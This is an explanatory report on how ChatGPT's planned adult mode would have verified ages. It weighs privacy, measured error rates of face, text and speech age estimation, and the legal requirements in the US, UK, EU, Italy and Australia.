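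People without an ID have the most obvious problem. EFF reports that 2.6 million adult American citizens have no government photo ID and that about 15 million have no driver's licence. The smaller figure is more relevant to ChatGPT, because Persona also accepts passports and several other documents. EFF also counts another 34.5 million adults whose licence or state ID doesn't show their current name and address, but this figure overstates the difficulty here, since OpenAI doesn't list a current address among its requirements. People without an ID can still verify with a selfie, unless Persona also requires an ID, as it may in Italy.

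A selfie is a poor alternative for some of these adults. EFF says that facial age estimation is less accurate for people with Black, Asian and Indigenous backgrounds and often mistakes adults from these groups for minors. It also performs worse on transgender people and may fail to recognise faces with physical differences. Rescorla and colleagues found that a face cannot reliably show whether someone near the age limit is above or below it, so adults who have just turned 18 have trouble whatever their background. This evidence is about the technology in general, and Persona's results for ChatGPT users could be better or worse.

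AVPA, the age-check industry's association, replies that estimating age from a face includes people who have no documents or don't want to use them. It does help many of them, but some people without documents also belong to groups whose faces the software misjudges. EFF reports that 18 percent of Black American adults have no driver's licence. A transgender woman may have to choose between software that misjudges her face and an ID that shows her former name. EFF reports that 43 percent of transgender Americans lack documents with the correct name or gender.

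The evidence of harm is weakest for adults seeking sexual-health information. EFF's strongest examples concern teenagers, who may rely on the internet where schools teach only abstinence. EFF also says that age-check laws have led some platforms to block information about reproductive health, which would affect adults too. But OpenAI restricts sexual role play in the teen experience, which is different from refusing to explain contraception. None of the reports of adults misclassified as teenagers mentions lost access to medical information. The more likely harm is that someone worried about an infection or an abortion doesn't ask, because she fears that ChatGPT will analyse the question or connect it to her identity.

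### Proving only that someone is over 18

Persona could share less by telling OpenAI only whether a user is at least 18, instead of sending a birth date. OpenAI has some use for a teenager's birth date because it shows when they will turn 18, but it doesn't have that reason to keep an adult's.

A zero-knowledge proof could reveal less about a user. She would store a digital ID on her phone, signed by a government or another trusted issuer. When OpenAI needed to check her age, the phone would calculate a proof that the signed birth date was at least 18 years ago. OpenAI could check the proof without learning her birth date or name, and she would not have to send Persona a selfie or an ID. Rescorla and colleagues rank this among the most private methods but note that it is not yet widely deployed.

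Song supports a related idea, the "double-blind" check, in which the website doesn't learn who the user is and the verifier doesn't learn which website she wants to use. With such a check, Persona could not have known that somebody was trying to open ChatGPT's adult mode.

Neither method helps someone who lacks the necessary ID, which is one reason to keep other options open. Rescorla and colleagues recommend letting users pick the most private method available to them, instead of making them try methods in a fixed order. Erotic chats would not be anonymous with either method, because OpenAI would still store them under the user's account. Better proofs would therefore mainly remove the risk at Persona.

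### Age signals from phones and app stores

OpenAI's European blueprint suggests that AI companies could rely on operating systems and app stores to determine age where possible. A phone could confirm to ChatGPT that its owner is an adult, and she would not have to prove it again for every other app. The blueprint also recommends methods that collect little sensitive data and a right to appeal mistakes.

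How private this is depends on how the phone gets the user's age. EFF distinguishes between devices that let people state their own age and those that require proof. People who state their own age disclose very little, but a teenager with his own phone could claim to be 18. Requiring proof makes lying harder, but it moves the selfie or ID check from Persona to a company such as Apple or Google. One check might then replace many, so fewer companies would hold a copy of someone's ID.

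Parents could also enter a child's age when they set up the child's phone. AVPA doubts that this is enough where the law requires a website to keep minors out, because children can pester their parents into changing the setting. People also use ChatGPT on desktop computers. Rescorla and colleagues found that device checks are less practical there, since users have more freedom to install their own software, so OpenAI would still need another way to establish their age.

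## How accurate the age system was and how accurate it needed to be

In early 2026 OpenAI relied mainly on its own age-prediction model to identify adults, though phones and app stores may one day provide that information. Simo's condition for the launch was that the model identify teenagers without mistaking adults for them. This requires a low miss rate (few minors treated as adults) and a low false alarm rate (few adults treated as minors).

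A system can do very well on one rate and very badly on the other. If ChatGPT treated everyone as a minor, its miss rate would be zero and its false alarm rate 100 percent. An overall accuracy figure can hide this kind of imbalance. If one user in eight is a minor, a model that classifies everyone as an adult is right 87.5 percent of the time but identifies no minors.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a 17-year-old with a job and a 19-year-old student both score 0.4 on the scale from 0 (adult) to 1 (minor), a threshold above 0.4 classifies the 17-year-old as an adult, and one below 0.4 restricts the 19-year-old as a minor. To avoid both errors, OpenAI needs better evidence that gives the 17-year-old a higher score than the 19-year-old.

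OpenAI never published a target for either rate. In January 2026 it promised to keep improving the model's accuracy but gave no current figure or goal. In November it conceded on its help page that "Age prediction is not perfect" and again gave no numbers. OpenAI may have had an internal target, but without a public one, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model ever met Simo's condition.

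### The 12 percent figure

The only error rate made public so far comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified 12 percent of minors as adults. The newspaper also reported that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week.

Other outlets repeated the 12 percent figure with small differences. Engadget kept the words "at one point" and The Decoder wrote "at times", so the rate may have been different at other times. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* left out this qualification but attributed the errors to the age estimation feature, so 12 percent is not the error rate of Persona's selfie and ID checks. Engadget described the 100 million as teens, and The Decoder described them as underage users. If the number includes 18- and 19-year-olds, there are fewer than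 100 million minors.

None of these reports gives the date of the measurement. OpenAI was still testing the model in a few countries in December 2025 and released it widely in January, so the figure could describe an early version or the one that most users got.

The reports don't give the threshold or its false alarm rate either. A good model with a lenient threshold and a poor model with a strict one could both miss 12 percent of minors. The ages of the minors in the test matter just as much, since a 12 percent miss rate would be impressive for 17-year-olds but bad for 13-year-olds.

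The test may also have left out teenagers who lie about their age, and the model may miss more of those.

In Engadget's account, OpenAI replied that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, but did not dispute the 12 percent figure.

### What the error rates mean for 800 million users

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in January 2026, according to Reuters. If 100 million of them were minors, an age system with a 12 percent miss rate would treat 12 million minors as adults.

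The false alarm rate is unknown. If it were, for example, 5 percent, the system would restrict 35 million adults along with the 88 million minors it caught. Adults would own 28 percent of the restricted accounts, even though the system would classify 95 percent of adults correctly, because ChatGPT has seven times as many adult users as minors.

The adult mode would be open to 665 million adults and 12 million minors. OpenAI could say that more than 98 percent of the people with access were adults, while a critic could say that one minor in eight had access. Both would be right, because the first figure is a share of everyone with access and the second is a share of minors.

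The table shows what could happen if OpenAI moved the threshold. All the thresholds and rates are invented, except for the 12 percent.

| Threshold | Miss rate | Minors treated as adults | False alarm rate | Adults restricted | Adults' share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 5 million | 14% | 98 million | 51% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 12 million | 5% | 35 million | 28% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 30 million | 1% | 7 million | 9% |

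In this example, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 keeps another 7 million minors out of the adult version but restricts another 63 million adults, or nine adults for each minor. The actual ratio depends on how well the model separates adults from minors, but because adults far outnumber minors, even a small rise in the false alarm rate restricts millions more adults.

These totals count minors who could have opened the adult mode if age prediction had been the only check. Fewer would have used it, since some would not have been interested and others would never have found the setting.

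### Why a second check helps less than it seems to

OpenAI could also have required everyone to pass Persona's check before using adult mode. If one minor in ten could defeat that check, 1.2 million of the 12 million minors whom the prediction model missed would get in if they all tried.

This calculation treats the errors of the two checks as unrelated, but they are probably related if Persona asks only for a selfie. A 17-year-old often both chats and looks like an adult, so the minors who get past the first check are also the most likely to get past the second.

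An example with 50 million younger minors and 50 million older ones shows how much difference this makes. The prediction model misses 4 percent of the younger group and 20 percent of the older group, or 12 percent overall. The selfie check misses 2 percent of the younger group and 18 percent of the older group, or 10 percent overall. About 1.84 million minors get past both checks, about 50 percent more than in the first calculation, even though neither check is less accurate overall.

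A 17-year-old who looks or chats like a 20-year-old can pass a selfie check or age prediction, but his own passport still shows his real age. Because an ID check fails for different reasons, it adds more protection than a selfie check with the same average miss rate.

Minors may also get more than one attempt. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, 27 percent would succeed within three tries. Attempts by the same person are not fully independent, because someone who looks 14 will look that age each time, so the actual share would be between 10 and 27 percent.

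The total of 1.2 million is also correct only if the 88 million minors the model identifies stay restricted. But OpenAI lets people use Persona's age check when an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version, because some of them are adults. Minors could try the same check. If all 88 million did and one in ten passed, another 8.8 million would get through, making 10 million in total. That is one in ten of all minors, the same share that Persona's check would let through without any age prediction.

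In practice, most of the 88 million would never try. OpenAI could also have required an ID from anyone whose account the model had restricted, which would have made the appeal harder to abuse than the ordinary check.

### Measured accuracy on faces

The best public evidence on any method of estimating age comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency that tests facial age estimation. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the tests, which NIST repeats as companies submit new software. The August 2025 edition covers 33 algorithms from 20 developers and uses about 11 million photos.

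Many of the results concern a rule called Challenge-25. Anyone the software estimates to be 25 or older passes, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. The seven-year buffer above the legal age of 18 allows for errors in the estimates.

Under this rule, the best algorithm, from the French company Idemia, passed 1.9 percent of 17-year-olds but only 0.1 percent of 14-year-olds. The worst algorithm passed 52 percent of 17-year-olds. Face estimation is therefore much less reliable for older teenagers than for younger ones, which is consistent with the assumption in the calculation about correlated errors.

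The technology has improved quickly. The best of the six algorithms submitted in 2023 passed 4.7 percent of 17-year-olds. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that by May 2026 the lowest Challenge-25 miss rate was 1.7 percent, plus or minus one percentage point. The article doesn't give the ages of the people tested, but if they were 17, the margin is too wide to show any gain over the best result from August 2025.

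These low miss rates mean that more adults have to take a second check. Idemia's algorithm sent 8.5 percent of adults to a second check with a challenge age of 22, 14 percent with a challenge age of 25, and 25 percent with a challenge age of 31. Hanaoka and colleagues gave every year of age from 18 to 71 equal weight, so people aged 18 to 24 made up 13 percent of the adults in this calculation. Even perfect software would have to challenge all of them under Challenge-25. The buffer affects almost only young adults, so a service with a larger share of them would have to challenge more of its users.

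To pass no more than 1 percent of 17-year-olds, the best algorithms needed a challenge age of 26 and the worst needed 36.

All these figures come from photos taken in American immigration offices, where people face the camera in front of a plain background. Results were often worse with webcam photos from border crossings. The newest algorithm from Yoti, the company that OpenAI reportedly used before Persona, passed 5.6 percent of girls aged 14 to 17 in the office photos and 19.7 percent in the border photos. A selfie taken in a dark bedroom may resemble the border photos more closely.

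Results also varied with the sex and birthplace of the person pictured. An algorithm from Innovatrics passed 17 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa but almost no 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. The miss rate for one group can therefore be much higher than the average.

NIST also ran the software on photos that the artist Noah Kalina has taken of himself every day for years. The estimated age changed by about one to three years on average from one day to the next, depending on the algorithm. Hanaoka and colleagues attribute this variation to things like his hair, clothes and lighting. A teenager who fails a selfie check by a small margin could therefore pass on another attempt.

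Patrick Grother, who works on the NIST tests, has said that face estimation is potentially as effective as checking the date of birth on an ID, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. This is more plausible for a 14-year-old or a 40-year-old than for a 17-year-old, whose age a genuine ID would show.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to Persona, which was not among the 20 developers in the August 2025 edition but may use software from one of them. NIST also did not test disguises, make-up or other attempts to fool the camera, which a teenager who wanted the adult mode might try.

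### Measured accuracy on text

OpenAI's model doesn't see faces. Research on guessing age from conversations is closer to what it does, though there is much less of it.

In October 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues in Beijing tested whether AI could recognise minors from conversations in which nobody states an age (*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*). They used computer-generated Chinese dialogues in which people sought emotional support or help with studying. The speaker was a minor in half of the 1,665 test dialogues. The team deliberately made the adults hard to tell from teenagers, for example by having them study for university or professional exams.

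Their best system was a general-purpose language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with added rules that made it quote evidence from the dialogue and check whom each clue was about. A mother who mentions her son's school, for instance, should not count as a pupil. The system missed 9.6 percent of the minors, and 93.6 percent of the speakers it labelled as minors were minors. These figures imply that it mislabelled about 6 percent of the adults.

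The same language model without the added rules missed 11.8 percent of the minors, close to the 12 percent reported for OpenAI. But it also mislabelled about 18 percent of the adults, three times as many as the better system. Two systems with similar miss rates can mislabel very different shares of adults, so the 12 percent figure is not very informative without a false alarm rate.

The results would also look worse with ChatGPT's mix of users, because half the speakers in the test were minors. If the best system kept the same error rates among 100 million minors and 700 million adults, it would restrict about 90 million minors and 43 million adults. About 68 percent of the people it labelled as minors would be minors, compared with 94 percent in the test.

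People find the task hard too. Fifty adults read 40 of the more difficult dialogues and judged 72.6 percent of them correctly. On five borderline dialogues they were right 54.8 percent of the time, little better than chance. Some conversations may not contain enough evidence for anyone to tell.

OpenAI's model could do better than these systems because it can also use an account's age and its pattern of activity over months. But it could do worse because real users share accounts, change the subject and sometimes pretend to be older. Zhang and colleagues did not test their system on a real service, and they caution against using its output alone for high-stakes automatic decisions.

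### Lessons from speech

The planned adult mode was text-only, so the accuracy of estimating age from a voice would not have affected who got access. But a November 2026 study of speech shows how much an error rate can depend on how researchers measure it.

In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models that process sound directly on recordings of American children under 13. Depending on the model and the recordings, between 2.5 and 42.5 percent of the answers put the child's age over 13.

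Both extremes came from the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o Audio Preview, which made few errors on clips of about 30 seconds and many on six-second clips cut from the same recordings. New ChatGPT accounts present a similar problem because they give the age-prediction model little data. If OpenAI measured its miss rate on accounts with months of history, the rate for accounts in their first week could be much higher.

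The 42.5 percent error rate also excludes cases where the model refused to answer. If a service treated the children in those cases as children, the rate would fall to 14.7 percent, and if it treated them as over 13, the rate would rise to 80.1 percent. OpenAI has to make the same choice about accounts it is unsure of. It has said it leans towards restricting them, but the press reports don't say how the 12 percent figure counted them.

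Repeated attempts also made a large difference here. In one set of tests with background noise, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong answer to the over-13 question only 6.1 percent of the time. But the researchers asked the question 27 times for each child, and 67.9 percent of the children passed as over 13 at least once.

Asking the model two questions reduced errors. When the researchers counted a child as over 13 only if the model said so and also estimated an age of at least 13, the error rate fell below 3 percent in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. The model tended to get the two questions wrong on different answers, so the second check could catch errors the first missed. Even so, in one of the tests, 23.6 percent of the children got past both questions at least once.

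The study also shows that a tested system can stop working without anyone noticing. A fault in the software that sent recordings to Gemini made them unreadable, but the model still gave confident answers. Its estimates averaged 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4. OpenAI would therefore have had to keep measuring its system's errors after launch.

All three models are older than today's best, which may do better. Stewart and colleagues also tested no teenagers or adults, so their results don't show how well the models can tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old or how often they raise false alarms.

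### What "industry standards" could mean

OpenAI did not name the standards its algorithm was supposed to meet. It may have meant that the algorithm was about as accurate as those of other companies that infer age from behaviour, such as YouTube. That could well be true, but outsiders would need error rates from OpenAI and those companies to check it.

OpenAI probably did not mean an agreed maximum error rate. NIST sets no minimum accuracy for face estimation because different uses have different requirements. Stewart and colleagues found no acceptable error rate in the regulations or earlier studies they reviewed, so they chose their own limits. They allowed 5 percent of children under 13 to be placed above that age and 1 percent to be placed above 18. The second limit is stricter because all the children were at least seven years too young for that group. A 1 percent limit would be very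 demanding for 17-year-olds.

OpenAI's 12 percent miss rate can't be compared fairly with those of face estimation algorithms because its false alarm rate isn't known. On NIST's office photos, 27 of the 33 algorithms missed fewer than 12 percent of both boys and girls aged 14 to 17 under Challenge-25, but that rule sends almost all adults under 25 to another check. OpenAI could presumably have lowered its miss rate a great deal by restricting most of its users in their early twenties, and its customers would have hated it.

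The 12 percent figure looks ordinary compared with research on text. It is close to the plain language model's result in the Beijing test and slightly worse than the best system's. OpenAI's reply is more plausible if it had this comparison in mind, though made-up Chinese dialogues are a weak guide to real ChatGPT accounts.

Face estimation has a standard way of reporting results. In its report card on an algorithm from the German company Cognitec, NIST (2026) defines the miss rate as the share of people of a given age whom the software places at or above a threshold, and defines the false alarm rate in the same way for people over the limit. It breaks the results down by age, sex and region of birth. OpenAI could report on its own model in this form without revealing how the model works. The hard part would be finding test users whose ages it had established independently and who used ChatGPT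 as ordinary users do.

### How accurate each gate had to be

If age prediction had been the only check, each percentage point in the miss rate would have given about a million more minors access to the adult mode. To limit access to 1.2 million minors, OpenAI would have needed a miss rate of 1.2 percent, a tenth of the reported rate.

Nothing published suggests that a model based on behaviour could reach that level without restricting a large share of young adults. The best face software keeps its miss rate for 17-year-olds to 1 percent only by challenging nearly everyone under 26, and the best text system missed almost 10 percent of minors. OpenAI had more data and might have done better. But if the rate at launch was anywhere near 12 percent, prediction alone was not accurate enough to control access to erotica.

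The limit of 1.2 million is arbitrary, but anyone who would accept 12 million should be willing to say so.

If everyone had to verify their age to use adult mode, the prediction model could have been much less accurate. A 12 percent miss rate would be tolerable in a first filter, because the minors it missed would still have to get past Persona. Mistaking adults for minors would also matter less for access to the mode, since those adults would have to verify anyway. OpenAI could then have chosen a stricter threshold, although this would have put adults with no interest in erotica into the teen experience more often.

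Keeping minors out would then have depended mostly on Persona's check. A selfie check with a threshold of exactly 18 would have been a weak barrier for 17-year-olds. A better design would have accepted a selfie only from people who looked at least 25 and asked everyone else for an ID. With software as good as the best in NIST's tests, and photos of similar quality, about 2 percent of the 17-year-olds who tried would have passed that selfie check on their first attempt. Others would have got in with borrowed or forged IDs, or by using an adult's account.

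In one calculation, Hanaoka and colleagues assumed that 60 percent of 17-year-olds would try to get past an age check, but only about 1 percent of 13-year-olds. They chose these numbers for illustration, but the pattern is believable, and it means that the teenagers most likely to try are also the hardest to detect as minors. The miss rate among 16- and 17-year-olds would therefore have been a better test of either gate than the average for all minors.

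## What the law would have required of the gate

As the law stood in late 2026, OpenAI could probably have offered erotic text with age prediction as the only age check in much of the United States and in the United Kingdom. Legislators wrote most age-check rules for pornographic websites, pictures and video, so the rules largely don't cover erotic text from a general-purpose chatbot. Where a rule does apply and lists the checks it accepts, it usually leaves out prediction from behaviour.

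The gap may not last, since the British government has announced an age check for sexually explicit chatbot features and a US Senate committee has approved a bill on AI companions.

### Texas and the Supreme Court

In 2023 Texas passed H.B. 1181, which requires a company to check that visitors to its website are adults if more than a third of the material on the site is "sexual material harmful to minors". The law defines this as material that appeals to prurient interest, describes or shows sexual acts in a way that is patently offensive for minors, and lacks serious value for them. The US Supreme Court upheld the age check by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

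The main dispute was over how strong a justification Texas needed. The trial court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the least restrictive means of reaching a compelling goal, and thought that encouraging parents to install filters would burden adults less. The appeals court asked only whether the law was rational. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, chose a standard in between. He reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, that this power includes requiring proof of age, and that the burden on adults is therefore incidental. His standard requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but it doesn't require the least restrictive means.

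That changed how such laws stood in practice. When the Court ruled on earlier internet laws in 1997 and 2004, age checks did not appear to be the least restrictive option, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*.

The ruling lets states require age checks but does not itself require any company to perform them. OpenAI's duties would have come from the state laws. The Court counted at least 21 other states with requirements similar to Texas's.

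ChatGPT would very likely have stayed below the one-third trigger, because people use it mainly for other things. It is unclear how a court would measure the share, because ChatGPT writes each reply for one person on request and has no stock of pages to count, as a website does. A setting inside ChatGPT would have been legally safer for OpenAI than a separate website for erotica, which would easily have passed one third.

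Restricting the mode to text would not have helped in Texas, since the definition includes material that describes sexual acts.

If the law had applied, age prediction would not have satisfied it. Texas accepts government ID or a commercially reasonable method based on transactional data. The Texas Tribune gives banking information as an example of the second and also lists digital identification as an option. Guessing age from chat topics and hours of use is hard to fit into either category, and a selfie alone fits neither, so OpenAI would have had to require the ID version of Persona's check. It might also have had to change that version, because The Texas Tribune reports that neither the website nor the verifier may retain identifying information, while Persona can keep an ID for up to seven days and OpenAI stores the birth date. Violations carry penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus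 up to $250,000 if minors get access as a result.

The Court did not decide whether a state could accept weaker checks, or whether it could require a chatbot to check ages. In a footnote quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Age Verification Ruling Tees Up Social Media Clash*, Thomas wrote only that ID and transactional data were "a legitimate legislative choice". A state that wanted to cover ChatGPT could try lowering the one-third threshold. But the more innocent material a law puts behind an age check, the easier it is to argue that the law burdens more speech than necessary.

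### California's two laws

California's law on companion chatbots would have required little of an erotic text mode. SB 243, signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, which is broad enough that ChatGPT could qualify. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take breaks, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing visual material that shows sexually explicit conduct or telling the minor directly that they should engage in such conduct.

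Written erotica is in neither category unless the chatbot urges the minor to act it out. The text-only design would therefore have avoided California's rule on visual material.

SB 243 also doesn't require operators to verify anyone's age. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cited the law as a reason chatbot companies need age assurance. That is sensible advice, but the law's duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows. If the age-prediction model misclassified a 16-year-old as an adult, OpenAI could say it didn't know. It is less clear whether OpenAI "knows" that a user is a minor when the model rates this as likely but not certain.

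The second law, AB 1043, makes that defence harder from January 2027. It requires operating system makers to ask for the user's age during device setup and to send apps an age bracket, such as 16 to 17 or 18 and over. The law treats an app developer that receives this signal as knowing the user's age range. If a phone sent ChatGPT the 16 to 17 bracket, OpenAI could not rely on its own model's guess that the user was an adult.

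The signal is only as good as the age someone typed in, however, because AB 1043 doesn't demand an ID.

### The GUARD Act

The federal bill, the GUARD Act, would be much stricter. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in April 2026, but the full Senate had not voted on it by the end of June, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), a critique by the technology policy think tank ITIF. OpenAI therefore had no duties under the bill at that point.

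Hawley's proposed substitute text, the US Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), would ban minors from AI companions. It defines these as chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or emotional interaction and also meet one of two conditions. The first is showing persistent affection or engaging with the user's emotional disclosures. The second is having a lasting persona and presenting as a character or a sentient being. A chatbot that plays the user's lover would clearly qualify. Writing a single explicit short story would not make a chatbot a companion, but ordinary ChatGPT might qualify because many people tell it about their feelings.

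On the day the law took effect, a company would have to freeze every existing account for an AI companion until the user verified their age, and repeat the check periodically. If ChatGPT as a whole counted as a companion, all its American users would have to verify their age, including those who never wanted erotica.

The bill accepts a verified ID, or an age held by a bank, an operating system or an app store if it comes from such an ID. California's device signal would therefore not be enough in its usual form. The bill also accepts "any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether a user is an adult", and OpenAI could argue that age prediction is one. But the method has to work "with reasonable certainty", and a model that missed 12 percent of minors would probably not meet that standard. The word "verification" also suggests something more than a background guess. Still,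 the text does not rule out prediction, and the decision would probably fall to the Attorney General, who could write detailed regulations, or to the courts.

A separate part of the bill applies to all chatbots, not just companion chatbots. It would make it a crime to offer a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or erotically describes such conduct to them. This wording plainly covers text. The fine would be up to $250,000 per offence.

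Under that rule, the miss rate could become evidence against OpenAI. If the company opened erotic chat to every user it predicted was an adult, while its own tests showed that it misclassified about one minor in eight as an adult, a prosecutor could call that reckless. OpenAI could reply that its system was as good as any other company's and that recklessness means more than knowing a safeguard is imperfect. Checking every user's ID would have given the company a far better defence.

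ITIF argues that the bill infringes on free speech, cuts out parents and takes useful tutors and coaches away from minors. The *Paxton* ruling only partly supports the bill's defenders, because it concerned material that is obscene for minors. Much of what an AI companion writes is friendly or consoling, not sexual, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether a government may require an age check for such writing.

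### Britain's exemption for text

Leaving out pictures and sound would have changed OpenAI's duties most in the UK. Since January 2025, Part 5 of the Online Safety Act has required services that publish pornography to keep children from it with "highly effective" age assurance. Under *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025), from the communications regulator Ofcom, pornography that an AI tool generates in answer to a prompt counts as published, even if only the person who typed the prompt can see it, and the company that offers the tool is responsible. A company whose tool could produce pornography by accident has to prevent it in practice, for instance with filters, rather than only banning it in the terms of service.

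The Act excludes pornographic content that "consists only of text", along with text accompanied by emojis or by GIFs that are not themselves pornographic. An explicit story from ChatGPT would therefore have needed no age check under Part 5 unless it included an explicit illustration or ChatGPT read it aloud, because the duty extends to audio. In either case, the age check would have had to be highly effective.

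OpenAI had reasons to choose text apart from this duty, including the risk of fake nudes, and press accounts of the design do not say it was trying to avoid the duty.

ChatGPT probably has some duties under the Act as a search service, because it searches the web. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot is not regulated if it doesn't let users interact with each other, doesn't search several websites and can't generate pornography. Search services must protect children, but Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) notes that they do not have to use highly effective age assurance. If users could share their erotic chats with one another inside ChatGPT, the Act's separate rules for user-to-user services might also have applied.

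### How Ofcom regards age prediction

Had the adult mode included pictures, prediction alone would have been a serious legal risk in Britain. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), a web page last updated in September 2026, lists seven methods that can be highly effective:

- matching a photo ID with the user's face
- estimating age from a face
- credit card checks
- open banking, in which a bank confirms that the user is over 18
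- checks with the mobile network
- digital identity services
- estimating age from the other services where someone has used their email address

Ofcom rejects self-declared ages, debit cards and mere contractual bans. Age prediction from behaviour is not on its list of accepted methods or its list of rejected ones, but the accepted list is not exhaustive, so OpenAI could have tried to make a case for it.

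The email method also infers age, so Ofcom has no objection in principle to estimating someone's age from the data they leave behind. The difference may be the strength of the evidence. An email address linked to a mortgage lender is strong evidence that its user is an adult, whereas teenagers and adults can both ask ChatGPT about algebra in the afternoon.

Ofcom hardened its position in July 2026, reporting "long-standing, serious doubts" about some models that infer age from activity on a platform. It said that in some cases these models might have failed to identify large numbers of children. Ofcom said services that use such models should replace them or add an accepted method, unless they can show with reliable evidence that their model is highly effective. Ofcom based this view on social media services and did not assess OpenAI's model, but OpenAI has not published the kind of evidence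 Ofcom wants.

Persona's check would have been more likely to comply, since both of its methods are on the list. But the whole process also has to be accurate in the laboratory, robust in actual use, reliable and fair. Ofcom expects companies that estimate ages from faces to set a challenge age above 18 and to test that a live person is in front of the camera. Companies under Part 5 also have to keep a written record of how their method performed and publish a summary of their approach. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

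### Britain's plans for sexual chatbots

The exemption for text is likely to matter much less once the government carries out its plans. In June 2026, three months after OpenAI shelved the adult mode, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced in *Growing up in the online world* (2026) that anyone will be able to use a general-purpose chatbot without an age check, but only people who "prove that they are over 18" will be able to use its sexually explicit features. Chatbots whose main purpose is a sexual relationship will be closed to minors.

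This almost describes the adult mode. DSIT makes no exception for text and is as concerned about conversation as about pictures. It reports that a 13-year-old girl had seen more explicit things online but found that role play with a chatbot "feels more real".

The word "prove" suggests verification, which would rule out prediction alone. However, DSIT writes in its chapter on age checks that many adults may not need to do anything extra if a platform can reliably work out their age, for example from how long they have had an account. That passage is mainly about the planned ban on social media for under-16s, but if the same reasoning applied to chatbots, a reliable prediction might be enough, at least for adults with long-standing accounts.

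Ministers will have to settle this in regulations, which Parliament gave them the power to make in April 2026 through the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act. A July follow-up, also called *Growing up in the online world* (DSIT, 2026), promises the first regulations, on social media, by the end of the year. Others are due within a year of the July document, which leaves for later the definition of which chatbots they cover.

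A second new law, the Crime and Policing Act, is less relevant here. The UK Government (2026) proposed the Act's chatbot power to protect users from illegal content, and erotica for adults is generally legal. *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes both Acts as routes to tighter rules for chatbots.

### The European Union and Italy

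The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, issued in July 2025 under the Digital Services Act, recommend age verification for pornography and treat age estimation as suitable mainly for lower risks or lower age limits. Age prediction alone would fall well short of this standard. The Commission has developed an app that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing who they are.

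It is much less clear that the standard would have applied. The guidelines interpret a duty of online platforms, which are services that store what users provide and spread it to the public. An erotic chat between an adult and ChatGPT is not spread to the public. The guidelines are also not binding, although the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the law.

European data protection law, by contrast, limits how intrusive age checks can be. NYU Stern quotes the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national privacy authorities, as saying that age assurance must be "the least intrusive possible". OpenAI could have cited this to defend predicting age in the background without requiring ID. A regulator could have answered that analysing people's conversations to guess their age is also intrusive.

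Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, has required pornographic websites and video-sharing platforms to verify users' ages since November 2025. An independent body must do the check without learning which site the user wants to visit. Prediction by the website would not qualify, and Persona's current check might not either, because Persona knows the request comes from ChatGPT. But the rule covers pornographic images and videos, so it probably would not have applied to a text-only mode.

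OpenAI may ask Italians for both a selfie and an ID, but the pornography rule is probably not the reason, since ChatGPT offers no pornography. A more likely reason is an older dispute, in which Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly because it had no age check.

### Australia

Australia's rules applied most directly to the adult mode while OpenAI was still planning it. Industry associations drafted codes on age-restricted material, and the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered the last of them in September 2025. They took effect on March 9, 2026, about two weeks before the news that OpenAI had shelved the mode. The codes cover AI chatbots that can hold sexually explicit conversations, so they would have applied to ChatGPT even if the adult mode had left out pictures. Companies that break them face penalties of up to 49.5 million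 Australian dollars.

A service must use "appropriate" age assurance before it allows such conversations. This test is looser than Ofcom's and allows more than one method. OpenAI could have argued that a well-tested prediction model was appropriate, particularly with Persona's check as a backup. The regulator could have replied that a model with a 12 percent miss rate was not appropriate, at least for erotica. Nobody has settled the question, because OpenAI never launched the mode.

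### The rules side by side

The last column assumes a text-only mode that opened to every account the model classified as an adult's.

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Accepted methods | Is prediction alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, with similar laws in at least 21 other states | H.B. 1181, for websites with more than a third sexual material | Government or digital ID, transactional data | No, but the law probably doesn't reach ChatGPT |
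| California | SB 243 on companion chatbots; AB 1043 on device signals from January 2027 | No age check required by SB 243; age bracket from the device under AB 1043 | Probably, unless the device reports a minor |
| US, federal | GUARD Act, a bill awaiting a Senate vote in June 2026 | ID, ages derived from an ID, other "commercially reasonable" methods | Unsettled, and not yet law when last reported |
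| UK, in force | Online Safety Act, Part 5 | Seven methods listed by Ofcom, others if highly effective | Yes, because text is exempt |
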